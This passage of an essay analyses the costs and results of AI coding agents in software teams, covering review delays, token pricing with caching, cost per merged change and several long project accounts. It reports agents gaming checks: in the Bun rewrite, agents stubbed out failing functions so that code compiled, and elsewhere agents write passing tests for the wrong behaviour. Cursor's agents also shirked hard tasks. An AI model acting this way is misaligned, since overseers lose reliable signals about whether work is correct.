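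In the Faros data, agents reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in the company's 2025 report, although the two reports cover different sets of companies. Review still took much longer than before. Automation may have lengthened parts of the review queue, since review comments grew in number and length, and Faros notes that agents tend to write more of them than people do. Faros didn't compare the pull requests that agents reviewed with the rest, so it's unclear from this data whether automated review sped up merging or caught more faults.

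There are good reasons to expect the limit to loosen. Autocomplete helped only with typing, while interactive agents also raised pull requests by 65%. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later steps. The recovery in CircleCI's build success suggests that the mechanical part of checking, whether a change builds and passes its tests, can improve within months. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, argues that engineering leaders should move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. Faros suggests sorting changes by risk, so that people read the security-sensitive ones and a trusted agent may check the rest.

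The harder part is judging whether a change does what the clinics wanted. An automated reviewer that reads the same request as the agent may misread it in the same way, much as agents in Multi-step SWE wrote tests that repeated their own misunderstandings. The rest of the team also learns what is in the code by reviewing it, and an automated reviewer wouldn't give them that knowledge even if it caught every error.

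Teams can avoid the review delay by merging code without reviewing it, though this lets more errors through. In the NBER model, unreviewed agent output has no value, but real teams ship it. Faros found 31% more pull requests merged without any review, human or automated. A company looking only at delivery speed would see an improvement, but Xia and Miller found that agents' lines needed more maintenance where projects skipped review, which suggests that some of the work is only postponed.

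If review does become easy, something else will limit delivery. Hans Dockter, whose company sells tools for build and test pipelines, argues in Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* that the next limit is deciding what to build. The dental team might reach that limit early, because its six people can talk to only so many clinics, and receptionists who have just learned one booking screen won't want a new one every week.

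## What agents cost in tokens

Agents also cost much more in tokens than assisted hand-coding. A language model retains nothing between requests, so at every step the harness resends the whole conversation: the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the output of each command and the model's earlier replies. The provider charges for all of that text every time. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites research by Bai and colleagues, which found that agent tasks use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as single chat exchanges, and that one SWE-bench Verified task uses about 4 million on average. A developer who writes the code herself and asks a chat assistant a few questions a day will spend very little on tokens.

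### How the bill adds up

Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. When a request begins with the same text as the one before it, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge much less for that text, which is called prompt caching. Storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5, and each reuse costs $0.20.

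Suppose the dental team asks an agent to add phone notifications, and the agent takes 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the text that the model reads with every request. The model writes 300 of those tokens, and the rest are file contents and test output. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the next 4,000 and the last 200,000, so the total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens

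The context never holds more than 200,000 tokens, but the model reads each of them about 50 times on average. Without caching, the team pays $40.40 for input and $0.60 for output. With caching, it pays $1.00 to store the tokens once, $1.98 to reread 9.9 million stored tokens, and the same $0.60 for output.

| Model | 100 steps without caching | 100 steps with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $20.50 | $1.79 |
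| Opus 5.5 | $41.00 | $3.58 |
| Fable 5.2 | $82.00 | $5.18 |

Fable 5.2 has twice the basic price of Opus 5.5 but costs only 45% more in this example, because Anthropic charges the same $0.20 for cached text on both.

Long sessions cost disproportionately more. Going from 100 to 200 steps quadruples the tokens the model reads, to 40.2 million, and raises the Opus bill with caching from $3.58 to $11.16. Two separate 100-step sessions would cost $7.16, provided the second doesn't have to reopen most of the same files.

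A real bill followed the same pattern. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded 28 days of work by one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, who used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The 31,901 requests averaged about 480,000 tokens each, and 99.3% of those tokens were read from the cache. The bill was $8,785 at list prices, compared with $77,059 without caching. Rereading cached text cost $7,601, and the model's output cost only $504. At Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost about $3,990, mainly because reading cached text now costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $0.50.

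The savings from caching also depend on when developers take breaks. If a developer leaves for ten minutes when the context has reached 200,000 tokens, the five-minute cache expires, and the next request costs $1.00 to store everything again instead of $0.04 to reread it. Storing text for an hour costs $8 per million tokens instead of $5, which would add $0.60 to the example session, so avoiding one such expiry would cover the extra cost.

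Even so, a team can't predict how many tokens a single change will use. In the cleanliness study, Claude Code did each task ten times on the same code, and the run with the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Bai and colleagues found differences of up to 30 times between runs of one task. The average over a month is much easier to forecast, as long as nobody changes how they work.

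### How the state of the code changes the bill

A developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks had agents write a 150,000-line application and reviewed almost none of the code. All the database access code ended up in one file of 17,155 lines. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes how the developer had Claude Code reorganise that file in 15 steps. After each step, a fresh agent made the same small change, adding storage for items that users want to watch, and the developer then discarded the change. Unlike a person repeating the task, each fresh agent started with no knowledge of the code from earlier attempts.

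| Stage | Lines in the whole database layer | Lines in its largest file | Input tokens for the change | Time for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 342 seconds |
| After six steps, mostly removing repetition | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 1,353 seconds |
| After 13 steps, with some code in separate files | 16,550 | 9,269 | 104,080 | 490 seconds |
| After all 15 steps | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 454 seconds |

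By the end, the change needed 83% fewer input tokens, although there was almost as much code as before. Removing repetition alone saved no tokens. The saving came once the agent could open only the part of the code it needed, which the earlier steps may have made possible. The change didn't get faster, though an overgrown build cache was slowing the tests.

The saving was worth 39.7 cents per change if Sonnet 5 cost $3 per million tokens, as the developer assumed. Anthropic later dropped its plan to raise the price from $2, so 26 cents is more accurate. The true saving is probably larger, because the developer estimated tokens from the size of the files the agent reported reading, at four characters per token, which leaves out the cost of rereading them at each later step. If the agent took 20 more steps with the extra 132,204 tokens in its context, rereading them from the cache would cost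 another 53 cents.

The reorganisation used at most five million tokens, including planning it twice, running the trial changes and some unrelated tasks. At 132,204 tokens saved per change, it will have saved more tokens than it used within 38 changes to that part of the code, which a project that lasts for years would soon reach.

Tokens were probably the smaller part of the cost, though. The developer's harness already included a refactoring step, but it had never led Claude to improve this file. A person had to point Claude towards the right kinds of reorganisation, and Claude still skipped the most valuable split. The developer discovered this after six hours and 40 minutes of mostly unattended work. At $50 an hour, one hour of the developer's attention costs as much as the tokens saved on about 190 changes. The test also used only one small change, apparently with one run per stage,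 so the differences between neighbouring stages could be chance. The nearly sixfold drop, however, is larger than the usual variation between runs.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026) is a better guide to ordinary code, and it reports a much smaller effect. It compares six pairs of Java and Python codebases. Agents made three of the pairs by degrading a clean codebase, for instance by copying logic and merging small functions into big ones, and the other three by tidying a messy one. Both versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer warnings from SonarQube, a static-analysis tool. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted the 33 tasks on each version.

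The agents passed about the same share of hidden tests on the clean versions (91.3%) as on the messy ones (92.1%), but they used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens on clean code. Some of the token difference could be noise, because input tokens also differed by 3.8% on six control tasks in parts of the code that were identical in both versions. On the other 27 tasks, the agents used fewer tokens on the clean version for 16 and more for 11. SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, employs both researchers and would benefit from a large effect, so their reporting a small one makes the study more credible.

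The averages combine two opposite results. Agents used 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code when tasks spanned several modules, but 1.8% more when tasks were inside one dense function or class. In the Java library commons-bcel, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and used 35% fewer input tokens. In the job-scheduling system Genie, the cleanup added methods around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more.

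The two tests are more consistent than 83% and 7% suggest. In both, agents saved tokens when they could find a small piece of code by its name or file and ignore the rest. Making code less repetitive or splitting it into more methods didn't help by itself. The dollar savings are similar too, since 7% of the $3.58 session is about 25 cents, or 18 seconds of a developer's time at $50 an hour. That is too little to justify tidying code just to reduce the token bill.

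Failures are a bigger expense. SWE-Effi found that unsuccessful attempts use four times as many tokens on average as successful ones. If a successful attempt costs $2 in tokens and a failed one $8, the average cost per success, including failures, is $4.00 when 80% of attempts succeed and $7.33 when only 60% do. The SWE-Maintain experiment showed that agents fail more often when they inherit broken code, so broken behaviour probably raises the bill more than untidiness does.

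### A cheaper model and more repairs

Using a cheaper model is an obvious way to cut the bill. After the 28 days with Claude, Pegatron's developer spent the next 28 days using Opencode, an open-source harness, with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2. Companies can run these open-weight models on their own computers, and Pegatron ran a compressed version on a server with four graphics processors.

Peng and colleagues classed a commit as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "patch". Fixes made up 113 of 246 commits (45.9%) with Claude and 275 of 367 (74.9%) with GLM. The longest run of fixes was 58 commits with GLM, compared with 18 with Claude. The researchers priced each fix at 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time, at $35 an hour. They calculated the server's cost by charging the developer either for a normal 160-hour working month or for all 672 hours.

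| Cost over 28 days | Claude through Anthropic's service | GLM, shared server | GLM, dedicated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and operations | $8,785 | $3,453 | $11,645 |
| Time spent on fixes | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

GLM on a shared server cost 40% less than Claude, including the extra fixes, and would stay cheaper until each fix took about 56 minutes. A server that one developer pays for around the clock costs more than Claude. At Opus 5.5 prices, assuming the same tokens and fixes, Claude's total would drop to about $4,980, less than GLM on the shared server, although the price of running open models may have fallen too.

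The difference in fixes is large, but a study of one developer can't show what caused it. The model, the harness and the compression all changed at once, and the second month's work started from a codebase with 90,000 more lines. The developer was also the paper's first author and knew the hypothesis. But 47 of the 113 fixes in the Claude month repaired tests or the build system, many of them while the team was expanding it, so the gap in faults caused by the models may be larger than the percentages suggest. GLM commits were generally smaller, and small commits are more often fixes, but the gap remained when the researchers compared commits of similar size.

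### Token bills and wages

The highest spending comes from companies that sell the tokens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, a researcher could buy 670 of the cached 100-step sessions every day. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that some use far more, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes rapid recent growth. These are list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, and its researchers run experiments on a scale that has little to do with maintaining a product. The figures show how much a person can delegate when nobody limits the spending.

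Uber is closer to an ordinary software company. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) reports that Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025, and that 95% of them soon used AI coding tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each. By April, Uber had spent its entire 2026 Claude Code budget. *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, as saying that the link between higher AI spending and successful features wasn't there yet.

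An exhausted budget mainly shows that the forecast was wrong. Huxiu roughly estimates that Uber spent $24 million over the four months, based on 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. A full year at that rate would be $72 million, about 2% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Macdonald's complaint is more serious, because even a small expense is a waste if users get nothing from it.

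Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool (江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar caps at Meta and AT&T. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while its total AI spending had stayed flat since April. Uber's methods follow from the arithmetic above. It caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, keeps the cache for an hour, shows engineers the running cost, and sends small tasks to cheaper models. For the same model, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. These figures track requests rather than finished changes, so they can't show whether Uber now gets more for its money.

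Caps matter more now that providers charge by use. Under a flat subscription, the provider pays when a developer leaves five agents running overnight. Stanciuc reports that GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new Copilot customers because its prices didn't cover agents' usage, and Copilot switched to billing by tokens around June 2026. With token billing, a team pays for every failed attempt and overlong session.

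At Uber's middle figure of $1,000 a month per developer, tokens for the dental team's six developers would cost $72,000 a year. If each developer costs $96,000 a year, the agents would have to add three-quarters of one developer's work, or 12.5% of the team's output, to cover that cost. The 20% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues attribute to interactive agents would be enough, with a little left over for extra repairs.

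ITPro also reports a Gartner projection that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. For someone who uses $12,000 of tokens a year and earns $120,000, that would take a tenfold rise in about two years. Meanwhile, prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by 5 to 10 times a year, and ITPro cites an index of token prices that halved between June and September 2026. If the price of the same work fell fivefold each year, developers would have to buy 250 times as much of it after two years to spend ten times as much.

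Gartner's forecast can come true only if people keep moving to stronger models and delegating longer tasks, as they have so far. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, attributes the jump in bills to heavier use of the better models of late 2025, which outweighed lower prices. Peng and colleagues' developer had already passed Gartner's threshold, because the $8,785 of tokens used in 28 days is more than the $5,600 that 160 hours of a senior engineer's time costs in Taipei. At the newer prices, the same use would cost less than the engineer's time. The forecast seems plausible for people who run many agents all day, and unlikely for a typical developer who supervises one at a time.

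### Cost per merged change

Neither tokens per request nor spending per developer shows whether agents are worth their cost. In GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, the company argues that a shorter reply can raise the total bill if it leaves out something the agent needs and has to ask for again. GitHub would therefore measure the complete task. For a project that keeps changing, a more useful unit is the merged change:

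cost per merged change = (tokens for all attempts + people's time + later repairs) ÷ merged changes that are not repairs

The full cost of a change includes wages as well as tokens, and counting tokens alone can reverse which approach looks cheaper. The tokens include those used on abandoned attempts, and the wages include time spent on review. InternetUA cites data from Jellyfish, which measures engineering teams, showing that the heaviest AI users produce twice as much for ten times the spending. Suppose a developer costs $8,000 a month and merges 20 changes with $200 of tokens, while a heavy user on the same wage merges 40 with $2,000. The token cost per change rises from $10 to $50, but the full cost falls from $410 to $250. The heavy user's advantage disappears if each change causes a little over three more hours of review and repair at $50 an hour. Other people may do that work, so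 it may never appear in the heavy user's own figures.

Repairs have to be counted in both the total cost and the number of merged changes, so a tool that produces more bugs also produces more merged changes and looks cheaper per change. The Pegatron figures show how much this matters. They count commits, which only roughly correspond to merged changes, but all of the work eventually passed review and was merged.

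| What the calculation includes | Claude | GLM, shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Computing ÷ all commits | $36 | $9 |
| Computing ÷ commits that are not fixes | $66 | $38 |
| Computing and time spent on fixes ÷ commits that are not fixes | $73 | $64 |

Per commit, GLM costs a quarter as much as Claude if fixes are left out. Counting the time spent on fixes, GLM is only 13% cheaper, and the two would cost the same if each fix took 23 minutes instead of 15. The developer added about the same amount of code in each month, so the gap is wider when measured by lines. With repair time included, GLM costs $73 per thousand lines and Claude costs $129. Lines are a crude measure, but commits also vary in size.

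Timing can also distort the figure. Most repairs to a change may come after the month in which the team merges it, so agents would look cheapest in the months when the team merged the most. The dental team could wait 90 days before calculating the cost of each batch of changes, for both agents and developers. It would then need to record in every fix which earlier change the fix repairs.

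## Reports from people who built long projects with agents

Few teams publish the records needed to calculate a cost per merged change, but some developers have written accounts of whole projects. These accounts cover things that trials and benchmarks leave out, such as clean-up days, abandoned versions and what happened once real users had the software. Each account describes one project, and the person who built it decided what to include.

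### Projects that agents built unattended

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Carlini gave the agents two weeks and no internet access, and built the harness and the tests, but the agents chose their own tasks. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of tokens, or about $10 a session.

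The agents did best while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could pick a different one. When they had to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had miscompiled some of its files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different set of files.

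The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, builds Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, and its output is less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs often broke things that worked. Near the end, Carlini added automated checks to stop agents from merging such changes. The blogger Willison (2026) summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI writes the code.

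Cursor's web browser was a larger experiment with a less finished result. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin says agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Hundreds worked at once, and Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the peak at about 2,000. Cursor hasn't published the cost, but Lin says this and several other experiments used trillions of tokens. Even at $0.20 per million, Anthropic's current price for rereading cached text, each trillion would cost $200,000.

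Lin had to redo both how the agents worked together and the browser itself. At first, agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file. They held their claims too long, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three, and they avoided hard problems. Lin then separated planners, which divide up the job and write no code, from workers, which each finish one piece. The first simple browser had a structure that couldn't grow into a full one. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin blames the original instructions for this. During a later run, agents badly broke the code by splitting it into many separate packages, but they got it working again within a few days.

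Lin also let agents merge code that contained small errors. When every commit had to be correct, one typo could stall the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin suggests keeping a separate, clean version for releases, with an agent fixing errors before each one. Cursor never meant the browser for outside use, and its chief executive wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Neither the compiler nor the browser was maintained through years of customer requests.

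### Products that people use

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that had users and for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers began with an empty codebase in August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. In five months, they merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but doesn't report what the tokens cost.

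Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. Later, the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, good or bad. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they couldn't keep pace. So they wrote their rules into the codebase and had agents regularly look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

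By February 2026, hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers had used the product. Lopopolo reports that the approach had worked well so far, but that the team doesn't know how the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

exe.dev's *Engineering with AI* covers a slightly longer period. In February 2026, an engineer stopped writing code by hand, and kept to this for six months apart from one three-minute lapse. The engineer joined exe.dev, which sells virtual machines that can run agents, and at the peak had about twenty of them, one per task. The post gives no token bill. It does describe the waste, including tasks that sat untouched for weeks and finished changes that passed every test. The engineer threw some of those away because they would have added complexity for years in return for a small convenience.

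The engineer also lost a whole tool, botd, which managed the other agents. Agents wrote all of it, and the engineer never read the code. Eventually even modest changes meant redoing large parts, and in about August it collapsed. Its records were in an ordinary database, so another agent could still search them. For the company's product, the engineer worked out the design with the agent before it wrote any code. The engineer reports shipping more work than in any earlier stretch of their career, but knowing the code in less detail. The post doesn't include a count of faults.

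The same person, working with similar models in the same months, built a tool that collapsed when they neglected its design and a product that kept running when they attended to it. This suggests that attention to design helped, but botd also had the harder task of controlling several companies' agents through one interface.

### Going back to writing by hand

Lalit Maganti's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* is about syntaqlite, a set of tools for people who write queries for the SQLite database. Maganti worked on it alone for about 250 hours over three months in early 2026, on evenings, weekends and holidays. Maganti's Claude subscription cost £200 a month, or about £600 if it ran for all three months.

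In January, Maganti delegated almost all the design and code to Claude Code. The result worked, but Maganti didn't understand large parts of it, and a few files had grown to several thousand lines. Maganti threw it all away and started again, mostly in a different language, this time making every decision, reviewing every change thoroughly and using the agent as a stronger form of autocomplete. The first public version came out in mid-March.

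Of these accounts, this one comes closest to comparing agents with assisted hand-coding on the same product, and Maganti kept the version closer to hand-coding. But the second attempt benefited from the first, which had proved that the approach could work and had produced more than 500 tests, many of them reusable. Maganti had also put the project off for eight years and credits AI with getting it started.

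The developer of k10s, a dashboard for Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many machines), took seven months to reach a similar point. Random Chaos' *After 7 Months of Vibe-Coding, a Dev Rewrites His Kubernetes TUI* reports that the work took about 30 weekends and 234 commits, almost entirely through Claude. Early progress felt ten times as fast as before, but when he switched back to older screens, he found empty tables, stale data and broken live updates. He then read the code for the first time, found a 1,690-line file in which a single structure held most of the program's data, and decided to rewrite the program by hand.

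The poster dropbox_miner wrote in *I'm going back to writing code by hand* that his mistake was designing nothing and expecting the AI to make coherent decisions over 30 sessions. He argued that written rules help an agent only if a person has worked out the structure first.

Accounts of whole teams going back to hand-written code are harder to find. In August 2026, antipurist asked a programmers' forum for examples in *Do you know of any company that went back to hand-written code?* Some commenters named Ford and IBM, but others pointed out that those companies had rehired staff without giving up AI-written code. The closest case was a start-up whose team had agreed to rework the messy core of its code. The code soon became messy again, partly because the AI restored old code from the project's history. The team's leader was considering a rewrite without AI, though the developers weren't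 keen.

A commenter from a company of 15 engineers reports writing the company's most important code without any AI, even autocomplete, and using Claude Code for routine parts such as account pages. Nobody can check these anonymous comments. Octomind, which builds AI agents, says in an undated post, *why agents DO NOT write most of our code*, that it had tried three coding tools for months and that people still wrote most of its code.

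### Agents on an old codebase

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was five years old and had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its team kept finding memory leaks and crashes, many of them from mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer had agents translate the whole codebase into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. About 64 agents worked at once on a pre-release version of Fable 5, and the tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner's team works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.

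Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had Claude write this down as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests.

Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents were running version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Both times, Sumner changed the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing the code by hand.

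The Rust version passed every existing test on six platforms before Sumner merged it, with no tests removed. The rewrite still caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of released versions. The check included code the feature needed, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, ran the same memory test on both versions. The old version used more than 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

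Bun (2026) released the Rust version on 20 August, and its follow-up two weeks later fixed 202 issues. That total doesn't separate faults caused by the rewrite from older ones.

Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand. At $96,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for the dental team, they would have cost $288,000, and the tokens cost a little over half that. If the work needed only half that time, the engineers would have cost less than the tokens. But engineers with the right skills probably earn far more than $96,000, and the larger gain was in time. The team couldn't go a year without fixing bugs, and Sumner says the realistic alternative was not to do the rewrite.

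Translating Bun was an easier test than building new features, because people had already designed it and the agents only had to preserve that design. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes similar work on a nine-year-old monitoring platform, where agents helped change 77,000 lines in five weeks to replace a scripting engine without breaking users' dashboards and alerts. iximiuz Labs' *Grounded take on agentic coding* describes building new features. The site's three-year-old codebase grew from about 100,000 to 150,000 lines, and its developer considers none of the new code slop.

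### Patterns across the projects

| Project | Time | People | Token bill | Redone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 1 | Just under $20,000 | Features that later changes broke | Works, but is hard to extend |
| Browser | About 1 week for the main run | Not published | Not published | Agent set-up and code structure | Partly works, not for outside use |
| OpenAI's product | 5 months | 3, later 7 | Not published | Constant clean-up | In daily use inside OpenAI |
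| exe.dev | 6 months | 1 engineer's account | Not published | One internal tool, many abandoned tasks | Product running, tool dead |
| syntaqlite | 3 months | 1 | About £600 | Entire first version | Released |
| Bun in Rust | 11 days to merge | 1 | About $165,000 | 19 known regressions | Released |

Most of these projects started fast, though OpenAI's was the main exception. They ran into trouble at very different times. Maganti gave up on the first version after a month, the compiler's agents were breaking old features within two weeks, and k10s lasted seven months of weekends. The amount of code and how much of it anybody understood seem to matter more than how long the project had been running. This fits the simple cost model, in which each change makes the next one slower, but none of the developers timed a typical change as the code grew.

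Throwing away a first version can be worthwhile. The month of work Maganti discarded showed what to build, and agents make a second attempt cheaper. Starting again is much harder once customers depend on a product, because some may rely even on its odd behaviour. Work also continues after launch. *Software Is Never 'Done'* (Akita, 2026) describes a newsletter system that Akita declared finished at 274 commits and that had 335 ten days later.

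None of these projects was also built by hand with AI assistance for comparison. Lopopolo's tenfold saving and Sumner's three engineers for a year are guesses, of the kind that developers in METR's first trial got badly wrong. People also rarely write about projects they quietly dropped, and dramatic collapses attract more readers than dull successes, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how often agent projects fail.

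Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and exe.dev all sell agents or services for them, so they have a reason to report success. Their admissions of failure are therefore more convincing than their estimates of speed. Syntaqlite and k10s were side projects whose developers had no such product to promote, and the agent-written code was scrapped in both.

### Tests and independent checks

Nearly all the authors credit automated tests. An agent runs the tests after each change, and the change is merged into the shared code only if the old tests still pass, so mistakes are found before other code depends on them. CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026) describes KubeStellar Console, which accepted about 81% of its pull requests over 82 days. Its maintainer credits the project's own checks, including 32 nightly test suites, rather than a better model, but can't say how much each check contributed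 because several things changed at once.

This practice has the best measured support. In the SWE-Maintain experiment, the disadvantage of building on agents' code disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests. The experiment shows that working code matters, but it didn't vary the amount of testing, so it doesn't show how many failures a better test suite would prevent.

Who wrote the tests also matters. The compiler's agents could compare their work with GCC, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks before the rewrite. Maganti's 500 tests gave false comfort, because a new case could still reveal that a component's design was completely wrong. The exe.dev engineer found that an agent could misunderstand a request, build the wrong thing and write passing tests for it. Zeng and colleagues saw the same failure in Multi-step SWE.

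A new feature often has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to use it to find its bugs. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter describes a bug on the main page of Claude.ai that erased what paying customers had typed while the page loaded. Anybody who had tried the page as a customer would probably have noticed it. According to the newsletter, Claude Code writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, presumably including much of the website.

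The exe.dev engineer recommends testing behaviour instead of internal details, because agents often rewrite the internals. For the dental team, a test that a patient with a cancelled appointment gets no reminder would still work after a rewrite. A test that one function calls another would have to be rewritten along with the code, and an agent might then change the test to match a mistake.

Several teams also use a second agent as a reviewer. Bun's reviewing agents saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including code that freed the same memory twice. Cursor gave its reviewers different information, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. No single reviewer caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Both reports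 come from companies that sell agents, and Faros's delivery records couldn't show whether automated review catches more faults.

### Small changes and regular clean-up

Small tasks help because the agent has less to keep in its context and a person can understand the result. Sumner gave each agent one file, and Cursor's workers each took one piece of a larger plan. The benchmarks support this indirectly, since the SWE-EVO tasks that no agent solved were much larger than the easiest ones. But larger requests are also harder in other ways, and nobody appears to have compared the repairs needed when the same long-running project is built in small changes and in large ones.

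A change can also be too small, like the partial fixes in ChainSWE that made later tests fail. A sensible unit of change is one complete behaviour, however many files it touches. OpenAI's team didn't keep its changes tiny either, averaging more than 600 lines per pull request (a million lines over 1,500 pull requests).

Regular clean-up removes bad examples before agents copy them. OpenAI's background agents look for code that breaks written rules, such as a custom helper function where a shared one exists. Carlini had one agent merge duplicated code, and Maganti restructured the code after every large batch. Maganti could often leave the clean-up to the agent but had to spot the larger improvements personally.

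The measured benefits of cleaning up code are smaller than the authors' enthusiasm suggests. Splitting one very large file greatly reduced the tokens needed for a later change, but ordinary tidying saved few tokens and didn't raise success rates. Clean-up may help people more than agents, by keeping the code readable for whoever has to review it or repair it during an outage.

The start-up's failed rework shows that removing bad code isn't enough if agents can find it in the history and bring it back. The team also has to record why it removed the code, or add a check that rejects it.

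### A person who owns the design

Maganti, the exe.dev engineer and the developer of k10s all blame their failures on leaving the design to agents. Maganti says tests can check a function because it has a fairly clear right answer, but the design of a whole program doesn't have one. In early March, Maganti spent several days manually fixing the commands that other programmers would use, because agents had no test for whether the commands were pleasant to work with.

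In practice, owning the design means deciding early what each part of the program does and which other parts it may depend on. The exe.dev engineer gives an example from a coding agent the company was building. The first design let the agent decide which commands should run in the background, which created many special cases. After more discussion, they settled on one rule, that any command still running after sixty seconds moves to the background, and most of the special cases disappeared.

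OpenAI's team wrote such decisions into its linters, programs that flag code that breaks a rule. Each area of the product has fixed layers, and a linter rejects code whose dependencies cross them in the wrong direction. The error message includes instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers. A commentary also called *Harness Engineering*, published on Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most, and shouldn't necessarily try to remove them.

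Cursor ran the most direct test of a shared design, though it sells the system it tested. In mid-2026, it gave an old and a new set-up of its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and had each build a version in Rust without seeing the original code. In the new set-up, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents, the code linked back to those documents, and agents split files that grew too big. With Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, the old set-up wrote 19,013 lines and passed 97% of the tests. The new one passed all of them with 4,645 lines, and its tokens cost $1,339.

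Cursor changed several things at once, so the test can't show which of them helped. The planners were also models, which suggests that having one agreed design matters, whether a person or a model writes it. But people had already decided what SQLite should do and described it in a long manual, which few products have at the start. Cursor found that the main constraint was describing the goal accurately.

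Evidence about the person's role is weaker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity grew more slowly when teams used written instructions, but this may only be because more careful teams write them. Nobody has built the same product twice with the same agents, once with a person in charge of the design and once without.

The dental team could try this practice with little effort. Before agents start on phone notifications, one of its six members could decide that the rule for when to send a reminder belongs in one place and have an agent write a check that rejects a second copy.
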